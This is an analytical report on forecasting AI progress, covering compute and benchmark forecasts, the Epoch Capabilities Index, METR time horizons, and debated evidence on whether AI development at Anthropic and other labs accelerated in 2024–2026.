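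In the data from before GPT-3, training compute grew 3.2-fold a year for all notable models and 6.9-fold a year for the largest. Extrapolating at these two rates gives a range of $0.8\times10^{25}$ to $7\times10^{25}$ FLOP for GPT-4 and $2\times10^{25}$ to $28\times10^{25}$ FLOP for Gemini Ultra. Each range contains the actual value, but the one for Gemini Ultra spans a factor of 15 after only three and a half years.

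The actual training compute values are uncertain. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 90% ranges that extend either way by a factor of three for a well-documented model and a factor of 31 for a speculative estimate such as GPT-4's. A forecast that differs from the GPT-4 estimate by a factor of three could therefore be exactly right.

These errors can be compared with those for older technologies because both are ratios over a number of calendar years. If Farmer and Lafond's relationship between the speed of a trend and the size of its yearly shocks held for growth as fast as OpenAI's, a forecast from five past changes would typically miss by a factor of about 1,000 after four and a half years, so a miss by a factor of 3,000 would be ordinary. The comparison is rough because the relationship comes from costs that changed far more slowly, and because compute depends directly on how much companies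 decide to spend. But it suggests that forecasters should put very wide error bands around very fast trends.

Growth in training compute may slow again. According to Epoch AI, longer training runs have accounted for about a third of that growth since 2018, and runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, training runs for frontier models will reach that length around 2027. Developers could compensate by using more chips.

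### Contests on MATH and MMLU

In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. The best score on MATH at the time was 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025.

The best model had reached 50.3% on MATH by the end of June 2022. The forecasters had expected this progress to take about four years, but it took about one. In *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, Steinhardt (2022), who had expected even less progress than the forecasters, described it as much faster than predicted. The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU and a video recognition benchmark, but overestimated progress on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberate tampering.

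The contest software may have caused part of the overconfidence. A contestant who commented on *AI forecasting one year in*, the review of the first year's results, said the software sometimes limited how wide a forecast could be. The contestant thought a wider forecast might have covered the MMLU result, but very probably not the MATH result.

Steinhardt then made personal forecasts for the following year and scored them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of the forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle. The large bias of the previous year was gone, though two results are too few to establish good calibration.

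The MATH forecasts are a poor guide to the average forecast because people remember them for failing so badly. A review of 64 resolved AI questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus found weak and inconclusive evidence of the opposite bias, towards expecting too much progress (Open Philanthropy, 2023).

### Predicting scores from compute and release dates

Statistical methods can replace some of this judgement. In 2024 David Owen tested whether training compute predicts scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that compute predicted the combined score but not the scores on individual tasks. A combined score should be easier to forecast because the forecast errors on separate tasks partly cancel in an average.

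Epoch AI now also uses Owen's approach in reverse. When a developer doesn't disclose a model's compute, Epoch AI can estimate it from the model's benchmark scores. Anyone who tests whether compute predicts scores has to exclude models with such estimates, or the test would partly check the scores against themselves.

Pimpale and colleagues backtested six methods on 38 language models and six benchmarks. The direct methods fit an S-curve to scores as a function of compute or release date. The two-step methods first fit a straight line to a general measure of capability, $z$, and then an S-curve from capability to the score. With release date $t$ as the input, this gives

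$$z = at + b, \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(cz+d)}}$$

Pimpale and colleagues used two measures of capability. Elo is a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer. PC-1 is the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, fitted each method to the earlier groups, and used it to predict the next group. The table gives the root-mean-square error for the best models, in percentage points.

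| Method | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was a better predictor than compute in both two-step methods, probably because it also reflects improvements in algorithms. But there were few frontier models to test on, and some test periods lasted only two months. The smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance, and the backtest provides almost no evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead.

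### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Elo to forecast scores on three benchmarks for January 2026. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software bugs, Cybench contains tasks from professional hacking competitions, and RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems. A RE-Bench score of 1 matches an expert's performance.

In a survey around the same time, 421 people predicted how AI would score at the end of 2025 on the same benchmarks, as well as on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, and FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports the results, which also provide a score for the statistical forecasts.

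| Benchmark | Start of 2025 | Statistical forecast | Survey median | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | – | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the survey median missed by 10 points on average. A forecast of no change would have missed by 30, so the survey has a skill score of about 0.67. No change is an easy reference to beat when scores are rising this fast. Extending each benchmark's recent trend would give a better reference, but most of these benchmarks were too new to have a reliable trend.

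The statistical forecasts missed SWE-bench Verified by 6 points and Cybench by 16, for a root-mean-square error of 12 points. This is somewhat larger than the same method's 9.5-point error in the backtest, as expected at a longer horizon. The survey's errors on these two benchmarks were almost the same, so neither approach had a clear advantage.

Extrapolation and human forecasters differed on RE-Bench. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to reach the expert level around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Models reached it about a year before the central forecast, but within the interval. The extrapolation used models from before the spread of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Pimpale and colleagues warned that reasoning models might make their forecasts too low. Survey respondents with high forecasts for RE-Bench often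 mentioned reasoning models, a change that human forecasters could take into account before it appeared in the data.

Judgement did less well on Cybench. The respondents' explanations suggested to Epoch AI that many did not extrapolate the existing trend, and that some expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents forecast scores close to 90%, arguing that benchmark scores quickly approach their maximum once they start to climb steeply.

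Forecasts for 2026 have only partial results. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits predictions that its author made in mid-January. By early March, the forecast for the length of software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate already looked too low. A prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal also seemed to have failed, but the outcome turned out to be more ambiguous. Scoring forecasts before their deadline makes underestimates easier to find than overestimates, because a forecast can be exceeded at any time during the year but can't be shown to be too high until the year ends.

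### Why benchmark forecasts are hard to score

A benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so even steady progress produces a curve that bends. If a model's capability rises by one unit a year in the S-curve above, its yearly scores might be 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. A trend-break detector applied only to these scores would report an acceleration and then a slowdown, even though capability rose at a constant rate.

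Ceilings also make errors in percentage points misleading. The survey's forecasts were off by 7 points for SWE-bench Verified and nearly 13 for OSWorld, but the two errors are almost the same size on the scale of the S-curve, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, where equal steps mean equal progress. Forecasters can convert scores to this scale only if they know where the ceiling is. It makes little sense to compare either error with those for technology costs, which have no such upper limit.

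The highest achievable score on a benchmark is often below 100%. Epoch AI cites analyses that put the share of faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified at 5% to 10%. In its own tests, all models together had solved 87% of the problems at least once, and the survey median and the statistical forecast were both about that high. Epoch AI doubts that faulty problems explain why scores stopped near 80%, but a forecaster who assumes a ceiling of 100% will still tend to predict scores that are too high near the top. For RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues assumed a maximum of 1.67, while Epoch AI's figures imply 1.82. Some survey respondents forecast scores above 1.82.

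Developers and auditors sometimes correct the questions later, which creates the same problem as revised economic data. The survey's forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* describes later changes to the benchmark. A backtest that used scores on the corrected version would grade the forecasters on a different test from the one they were asked about.

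Contamination, the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data, can raise scores without any real improvement because the model can partly rely on memory. SWE-bench Verified is especially vulnerable to contamination because its 500 problems come from public software projects whose fixes are also public. Companies also work specifically on raising their scores on it, so the trend may reflect effort on that one test more than general ability. A forecaster who extrapolates such a trend may predict the score correctly but still be wrong about what models can do.

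Test conditions also change. A model's score on SWE-bench Verified depends heavily on the software that gives it tools, prompts and repeated attempts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with the simple setup that Pimpale and colleagues used and 62% with the best public setup, a gap larger than any forecast error in the table. Their separate forecast for simple setups was 54%, and it would be unfair to score it against the 80.9% that the best system achieved. The RE-Bench result has a similar weakness, because it covers only five of the seven tasks and not all of the strongest models.

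Series of best scores have a further bias, because luck can only raise a record. Suppose ten models each have an 80% chance of solving any one of 500 problems. If their successes are independent, the best of the ten should score nearly 83%. As developers release more models, this effect alone pushes the record up. The record also depends on which results evaluators have found. Epoch AI first gave the final OSWorld score as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which doubled the survey's error.

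## Accelerations reported in AI capability indices since 2024

AI models soon reach the ceiling of any single benchmark, so researchers use measures that cover many tests or tasks to check whether AI progress has sped up. The two best known are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Both began rising faster in 2024, and the ECI kept rising at the faster rate until at least mid-2026. A second acceleration, in Anthropic's Claude models since late 2025, is harder to distinguish from a one-off jump.

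### How the two measures work

Epoch AI builds the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with a method that Ho and colleagues tested on simulated data. The method puts models evaluated on different benchmarks on one scale, where only the differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. Steady progress appears as a straight line when the scores are plotted against time, with no need for logarithms. The 90% intervals for recent leading models extend about three points above and below their scores.

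For the time horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length $d$ is the geometric mean of the times they needed when they succeeded. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve for its chance of success:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b\ln d)}}$$

The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this chance is one half, and it equals $e^{a/b}$. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This describes how hard the tasks are rather than how long the model takes, since models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so analysts look for breaks in the trend of its logarithm.

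### The break of 2024

When METR introduced the time horizon measure in March 2025, it estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, though only a few models supported the faster trend. An update by METR (2026) used a larger set of tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. METR left out many of the other models because they were no longer available or had been far behind the best models when they came out. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for the best models.

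In December 2025 Epoch AI reported a similar change in the ECI, which it dated to April 2024, 20 months earlier. The best score had risen by about 8 points a year before the change and by about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch AI also found that the time horizon had grown 40% faster since October 2024.

The old rate is the weakest part of this finding. Epoch AI measured it by extending the index back to December 2021, and warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. In the published scores, the record score rose by 9.9 points a year between Google DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021 and GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. Starting three months later, with GPT-3.5, gives only 4.2 points a year. The new rate of 15 points a year is therefore 1.5 or 3.6 times the old one, depending on the starting model. The record had also gained only about 1.5 points in the 13 months between GPT-4 and the April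 2024 break, so some of the acceleration may be a catch-up, like the fall in solar prices after 2008.

Epoch AI links the break to reasoning models and to developers' growing use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. But the first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, five months after the estimated break. Models without reasoning also started improving faster. In the Epoch AI table of September 2026, their best score rose by 1.4 points between March 2023 and April 2024, and then by 10 points in less than 11 months. Part of this contrast may come from an overestimate of GPT-4's score, whose 90% interval runs from 121 to 130. If that score were 121, the earlier rate would have been about 6 points a year and the later one 11. Reasoning models probably explain much of the acceleration, but something else seems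 to have started it.

### A backtest of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most thorough test of the break. It fitted eight curves to earlier data and compared how well they predicted later data. In the table, $y$ is the capability measure and $t$ is the number of years since the first observation.

| Curve | Form | Implied progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | $a + bt$ | Constant rate |
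| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | A jump and a new rate |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a break between them | Constant, or one change of rate |
| Log-augmented linear | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Very slow acceleration |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | $a + b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p > 1$ | Acceleration that depends on $p$ |
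| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | Growth at a constant percentage rate |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Infinite capability at date $t_0$ |

Because Epoch AI used the logarithm of the time horizon, even the straight line represents exponential growth in the horizon itself, and the exponential curve represents much faster growth.

The researchers applied these curves to four metrics. Two were the ECI, extended back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022, and the METR time horizon. They built the other two themselves, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine learning code. For the mathematics index, the chance that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

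$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The WeirdML index works in almost the same way, after a correction for lucky guesses and for questions on which no model can score 100%.

The choice of models can create an apparent acceleration, because a series with more frequent releases can seem to rise faster. Epoch AI therefore prepared each metric in four ways: keeping only models that set a record, keeping the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, recording the best score available on each day, and drawing straight lines between records. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

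The researchers tested the curves on expanding windows of data. They fitted every curve to the data in a window, measured its errors on later data, then added one observation to the window and repeated the process. The first window ended in June 2024 for the ECI and between January 2024 and January 2025 for the other metrics. The researchers calculated the root-mean-square error for the next observation and for all observations within three, six, nine and 12 months, having chosen six months as the main horizon in advance. To check how robust each top ranking was, they dropped single observations, or a tenth of the days at a time, and ranked the curves again. Any curve that beat the original top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these trials counted as one of the best.

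Epoch AI found strong evidence against a constant rate of progress since 2023 on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Across these three metrics, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. The line for reasoning models started higher and was about two to three times as steep as the line for other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line gave the best forecasts.

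This is much better evidence than a good fit to known data, but it includes only a few independent tests. The ECI forecasts cover June 2024 to April 2026, which is fewer than four separate six-month periods. The results on all three metrics reflect the same event, the arrival of reasoning models. The winning curve also benefits from hindsight, since nobody in June 2024 could have known that a new kind of model would soon need its own trend line.

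Several accelerating curves performed nearly as well as the reasoning split, so the backtest can't distinguish a single break from continuing acceleration. Their forecasts hardly differ six months ahead but diverge widely over several years. In METR's original 2025 analysis, by contrast, an exponential trend fit the time horizon much better than a hyperbolic one, but that analysis covered models only up to March 2025, when there were few reasoning models to fit.

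Epoch AI offers two explanations for why no acceleration was detected on WeirdML. The first is that models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, conditions developers have not trained them for. The second is that only about a year of data predates reasoning models, too little to detect a break reliably. If the first explanation is right, the acceleration is partly specific to the tasks developers train for. The other three metrics consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easy to apply.

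### How long the faster rate lasted

Models released after these analyses provide a cleaner test of whether the acceleration persisted. The best ECI score rose from 155.1 in December 2025, with GPT-5.2 Pro, to 162.5 in June 2026, with Claude Fable 5, a rate of 15 points a year. A forecast made in December using the new rate of 15 would have predicted the June score almost exactly, while the old rate of 8 would have given 159.0. By the definition of persistence, the 2024 acceleration had lasted for about two years.

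Epoch AI's newest table, which uses data from 1 September 2026, shows growth of 14 points a year for reasoning models since September 2024 and 6 points a year for other models up to February 2025. Claude Fable 5 still held the record, because no model released after it, up to 13 August, had beaten it. If the nine weeks without a new record are counted, the rate since December falls from 15 points a year to 11, slightly closer to the old rate of 8 than to the new rate of 15, so the conclusion about whether the acceleration has persisted can change in a single summer.

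A pause of this length is normal, however. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the record rose by only 0.3 points in more than three months, and then by almost 5 points in the next four weeks. Epoch AI's trend line stood at 164.5 on 13 August, and Fable 5's score was still within the 90% prediction interval for the next leading model, which ran from 161.2 to 169.9.

The table also shows how much the scores change between versions of the data. In the December 2025 version, Gemini 3 Pro led with 154.0 points and GPT-5.2 had 152.0. In the later version, GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead, with 153.3 points to Gemini 3 Pro's 153.1. New benchmark results can change a model's score by more than a month's progress.

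Whether the gap between 6 and 14 points a year could be chance depends on the noise model, as it did for solar prices. By a rough calculation from the table, the gap is about six standard errors if the records scatter independently around two lines, but about two if the deviations accumulate as in a random walk. The records look more like independent scatter, because unusually large gains have tended to be followed by unusually small ones (correlation about −0.6), as errors in measuring each model would produce. But with 13 records over less than two years, slower shocks to progress itself could easily go unnoticed.

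### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI, includes internal benchmarks and unreleased models. In 2026 Anthropic used it to check whether Claude Mythos Preview, a new and more powerful type of model, marked an acceleration. It divided the slope after a chosen breakpoint by the slope before it, and got a ratio of 1.86 with one breakpoint and 4.28 with another.

A simple calculation shows why the ratio varied so much. Before Mythos Preview, eight Anthropic models followed a line that rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. Suppose the second slope runs from a point on the old line to Mythos Preview, $T$ years later. The ratio is then

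$$1 + \frac{5.8}{13.6\,T}$$

The same jump gives a ratio of about 1.9 if the period starts six months before Mythos Preview and about 4.3 if it starts seven weeks before. Only the later start would have raised an alarm at the threshold of 2 that Ho and colleagues used on real data.

Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released soon afterwards, in April 2026, was only 1.0 point above the earlier trend line. Anthropic judged this to be within the trend's error bars. The slope ratio calculation excluded Opus 4.7 because it did not beat Mythos Preview. This is a serious flaw in a test of whether an acceleration persisted, since counting only record-setting models leaves out those that would show a return to the old pace.

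The result fitted a one-off jump quite well. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* considers several explanations, including a fluke. Anthropic had also been behind on the ECI and may have caught up, or it may have made an unusually large increase in training compute, which would bring later progress forward without raising the long-run rate. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large.

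METR's time horizon measurements couldn't settle whether AI capabilities had accelerated. When METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

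The AECI provides the main public evidence, and the estimate varies with the choice of data and model.

| Calculation | New rate divided by old rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |

The range in the second row is a better guide to the uncertainty than the interval in the first, because the interval assumes that METR's main method is the right one. A figure of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. METR suggests two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than its own scores indicated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

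Readers can check only part of the evidence. METR wrote that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", with the stated aim of keeping it from other AI developers. The redacted material may well support a faster or slower pace than the AECI does, and METR reported that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, found that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. Google's public models show no acceleration on the ECI either. The company's best score rose by 18 points a year between May 2024 and June 2025, and by 9 or 10 points a year from then until August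 2026. Some of that slowdown may be due to the release schedule, since the latest Google model in the table belongs to the smaller Flash series.

### A jump without a new slope

A jump in the middle of a year makes progress look faster across the whole year. If Mythos had raised Anthropic's index by 5.8 points halfway through the year and progress had otherwise continued at 13.6 points a year, the total gain would be 19.4 points, or 1.4 times the old rate. A line fitted through evenly spaced models would be steeper, at 1.6 times the old rate, because a step in the middle tilts the line. The fitted rate of 1.6 is within METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

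The main evidence against a pure jump comes from the models that came after Mythos Preview, which a pure jump would put on a line parallel to the old one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone can support a single jump at Mythos, but argues that the internal models rule it out. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to METR's 1.9.

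dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, tried a version with both. A jump at Mythos plus a new slope fitted METR's published data quite well, and the slope was 1.63 times the old one. Starting the new slope ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for the model to affect research, gave 1.69. Anthropic's progress therefore still looks faster after allowing for a jump, but by about two-thirds instead of by 90%. These fits use only a few models and leave out the smaller Sonnet ones, so they don't pin down the slope.

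METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. As dprkay points out, this claim may apply only to the slope. A single large increase in training compute for Mythos could still have contributed to the jump.

### One speed-up per company

The trend in an index's top scores can hide differences between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist responded to METR's assessment by separating the ECI scores of OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI sped up in 2024 and took the lead, so its trend became the overall trend. Anthropic sped up by about as much, but not until late 2025. On this reading, each company doubled its pace once, and no company is improving at four times the original rate.

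Epoch AI's September table broadly supports this. The rates below run from the first model in each period to the last.

| Company | Earlier period | Points a year | Later period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 to August 2024 | 2 | September 2024 to April 2026 | 16 |
| Anthropic | February 2024 to September 2025 | 13 | September 2025 to June 2026 | 22 |

Anthropic's rate before February 2024 was about 11 points a year, so its models show no sign of a break in 2024. OpenAI's rate much more than doubled, partly because its earlier period includes the plateau after GPT-4. Anthropic's later rate depends heavily on Fable 5. It falls from 22 points a year to 16 if the period ends 12 days sooner, with Opus 4.8.

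nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning simply reached Anthropic later. This would also help to explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 with all developers included. METR's comparison period began in March 2024, so it contains a year of OpenAI's faster progress, which raises the old rate. The weakness of the idea is that Anthropic already had a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. The delay has to lie in how intensively Anthropic trained its models to reason, and outsiders have no data on that.

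If nostalgebraist is right, one new training method caused the accelerations at both OpenAI and Anthropic. They would then count as one break, not two, and the second would give little reason to expect a third acceleration.

### Errors shared by the measures

The ECI, the AECI and the time horizon all depend on tasks whose answers a computer can check. If progress on such tasks sped up because developers trained for them, all three measures would show an acceleration, and their agreement would not be evidence that progress had sped up on other kinds of work.

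In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's measurements. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models were weaker on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Low performance on these tasks does not show that progress is slow, and only repeated measurements could test for a trend.

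Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated time horizons with data OpenAI and Google have published on their internal AI use. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the horizons from ECI scores, so some of the gap may come from that conversion. A constant gap would not affect the growth rate, but Naam finds that the gap is widening. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolated one.

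The scale of the time horizon is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how difficulty for AI varies with task length. Difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose almost in proportion to the logarithm of task length elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model series that improves at a constant rate would appear to speed up when its time horizon reaches 2 minutes and slow down when it passes 30. GPT-5's time horizon was already well above 30 minutes in August 2025, so this effect can't explain fast growth since then.

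For the AECI, METR notes that models are approaching the maximum score on more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks. Near the maximum, a tiny improvement in score corresponds to a large gain in estimated capability, which makes the estimates noisier. dprkay suggests that the index could also be biased towards a straight line, whatever the underlying progress, because people create harder benchmarks in response to better models and developers train models in response to benchmarks. Such a bias would hide a gradual acceleration or make it look like a sudden break.

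### AI-assisted research

METR attributes the acceleration to AI now speeding up AI development. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Because METR distinguishes what started the acceleration from what sustains it, its view is compatible with nostalgebraist's account of the start. The reasons for the 80% figure are among the redacted evidence.

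Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI would have to help. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. In Cotra's model, capability grows through more training compute and through better algorithms. If $g_c$ and $g_s$ are the two contributions, and total growth doubles while $g_c$ stays the same, growth from algorithms has to increase by a factor of

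$$\frac{2(g_c+g_s)-g_c}{g_s} = 2 + \frac{g_c}{g_s}$$

This is 3 if the two contributions were equal at first, and 2.5 if algorithms contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of each, so labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive. Good ideas also run out sooner when researchers find them faster. Cotra therefore arrives at a factor of about 10 today, close to the factor of 12 that Anthropic employees reported informally. Such self-reports are weak evidence, and the calculation can't confirm that progress doubled because it assumes the doubling. It does show that AI would have to make researchers far more productive to explain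 the doubling, and a change that large should leave clear traces inside a company.

*Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) argues that some data published by OpenAI count against METR's conclusion. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so a similar boost should be visible in OpenAI's data. OpenAI researchers' use of AI had risen by about 900% since July, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. The objection is reasonable, though better-chosen experiments could speed up progress even if researchers don't run more of them.

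Another analysis of OpenAI's models, published by METR on 24 November 2026, did find an acceleration. Around March 2026, the models began improving faster at predicting text in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks ordinary causes can explain this. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and a model from around that time combined two years of accumulated research. Solving the problems behind that failure would then have released a backlog of progress, much as the end of the silicon shortage did for solar prices. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation unless someone offers a better one.

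Google DeepMind's steady index is also hard to reconcile with a general boost from AI, because AI wrote most of that company's production code too. However, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its own successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The interview appeared about a month after the company reported no speed-up.

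The 2024 acceleration shows that the size of a break is not enough to identify its cause. As nostalgebraist points out, nobody attributed it to AI coding assistants, which were not good enough then. A change in training methods apparently doubled the pace without them. Hiring may also have contributed at Anthropic, as two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned it. Another researcher's preferred explanation was a non-AI factor, which is redacted in the assessment.

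The competing explanations predict different growth rates for the AECI. After a pure jump, growth should fall back to about 14 points a year. After a late switch to a better training method, it should stay near the recent rate, which dprkay reads from METR's chart as 29 points a year. If AI-assisted research is compounding, growth should keep increasing. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) gave the newest figures on 4 December: Anthropic's best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, had an AECI of 179.4, and an unreleased model had reached 186.3. The 6.9-point gap equals about three months of progress at the recent rate and six months at the old one. A commenter there judged the new score in line with Anthropic's recent pace, which would fit a constant faster rate better than a further acceleration.

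## What hit and false-alarm rates mean for monitoring AI

The probability that a reported acceleration is real depends on the detector's hit and false-alarm rates and on how common real accelerations are, which Bayes' rule combines. The results matter because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for faster AI progress, and in 2026 the company and outside evaluators disagreed about whether progress had crossed it.

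### The chance that an alarm is right

Suppose the pace of AI progress has a 10% chance of doubling in any given year, and a detector finds 80% of real doublings within the year but raises a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured all three for AI. Out of 1,000 years, 100 would contain a real doubling, and the detector would find 80 of them. The other 900 years would produce 90 false alarms. So 80 of the 170 alarms, or 47%, would be right.

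With a base rate $p$, a hit rate $h$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, the general formula is

$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{ph}{ph + (1-p)f}$$

The table keeps the hit rate at 80%. Its last column uses the 38% average false-alarm rate that Ho and colleagues found in simulations without an acceleration, with each simulation counted here as one year.

| Yearly chance of a real doubling | 5% false alarms | 10% false alarms | 38% false alarms |
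|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 30% | 10% |
| 10% | 64% | 47% | 19% |
| 20% | 80% | 67% | 34% |

Raising the hit rate would make alarms only a little more reliable. In the original example, even a detector that found every real doubling would be right in only 53% of its alarms, whereas halving the false-alarm rate with the hit rate unchanged would make 64% of alarms correct. After a year with no alarm, the chance that the pace has doubled falls from 10% to 2.4%.

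The base rate is the hardest of the three numbers to estimate. The ECI covers less than five years and has had one clear break, which suggests a rate of about 20% a year, but a single event is compatible with anything from under 1% a year to about one break a year. Forecasters can also be badly wrong about the base rate. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded from METR's findings at Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the same forecasters' most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. With a base rate of 4%, an alarm from the detector in the example would be right 25% of the time. The forecasters still changed their forecasts substantially, which is reasonable if METR's evidence was much stronger than one alarm, or if the model behind the 4% was wrong.

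Even a real doubling may not last. Only one of the five historical accelerations counted earlier persisted, although three of the five stayed fast for at least seven years. Multiplying 47% by one in five gives a 9% chance that an alarm marks a lasting change, and multiplying it by three in five gives a 28% chance that it marks one that lasts at least seven years. These calculations are valid only if the base rate includes temporary doublings. If it includes only lasting ones, temporary accelerations already count as false alarms, and multiplying again would count the same risk twice.

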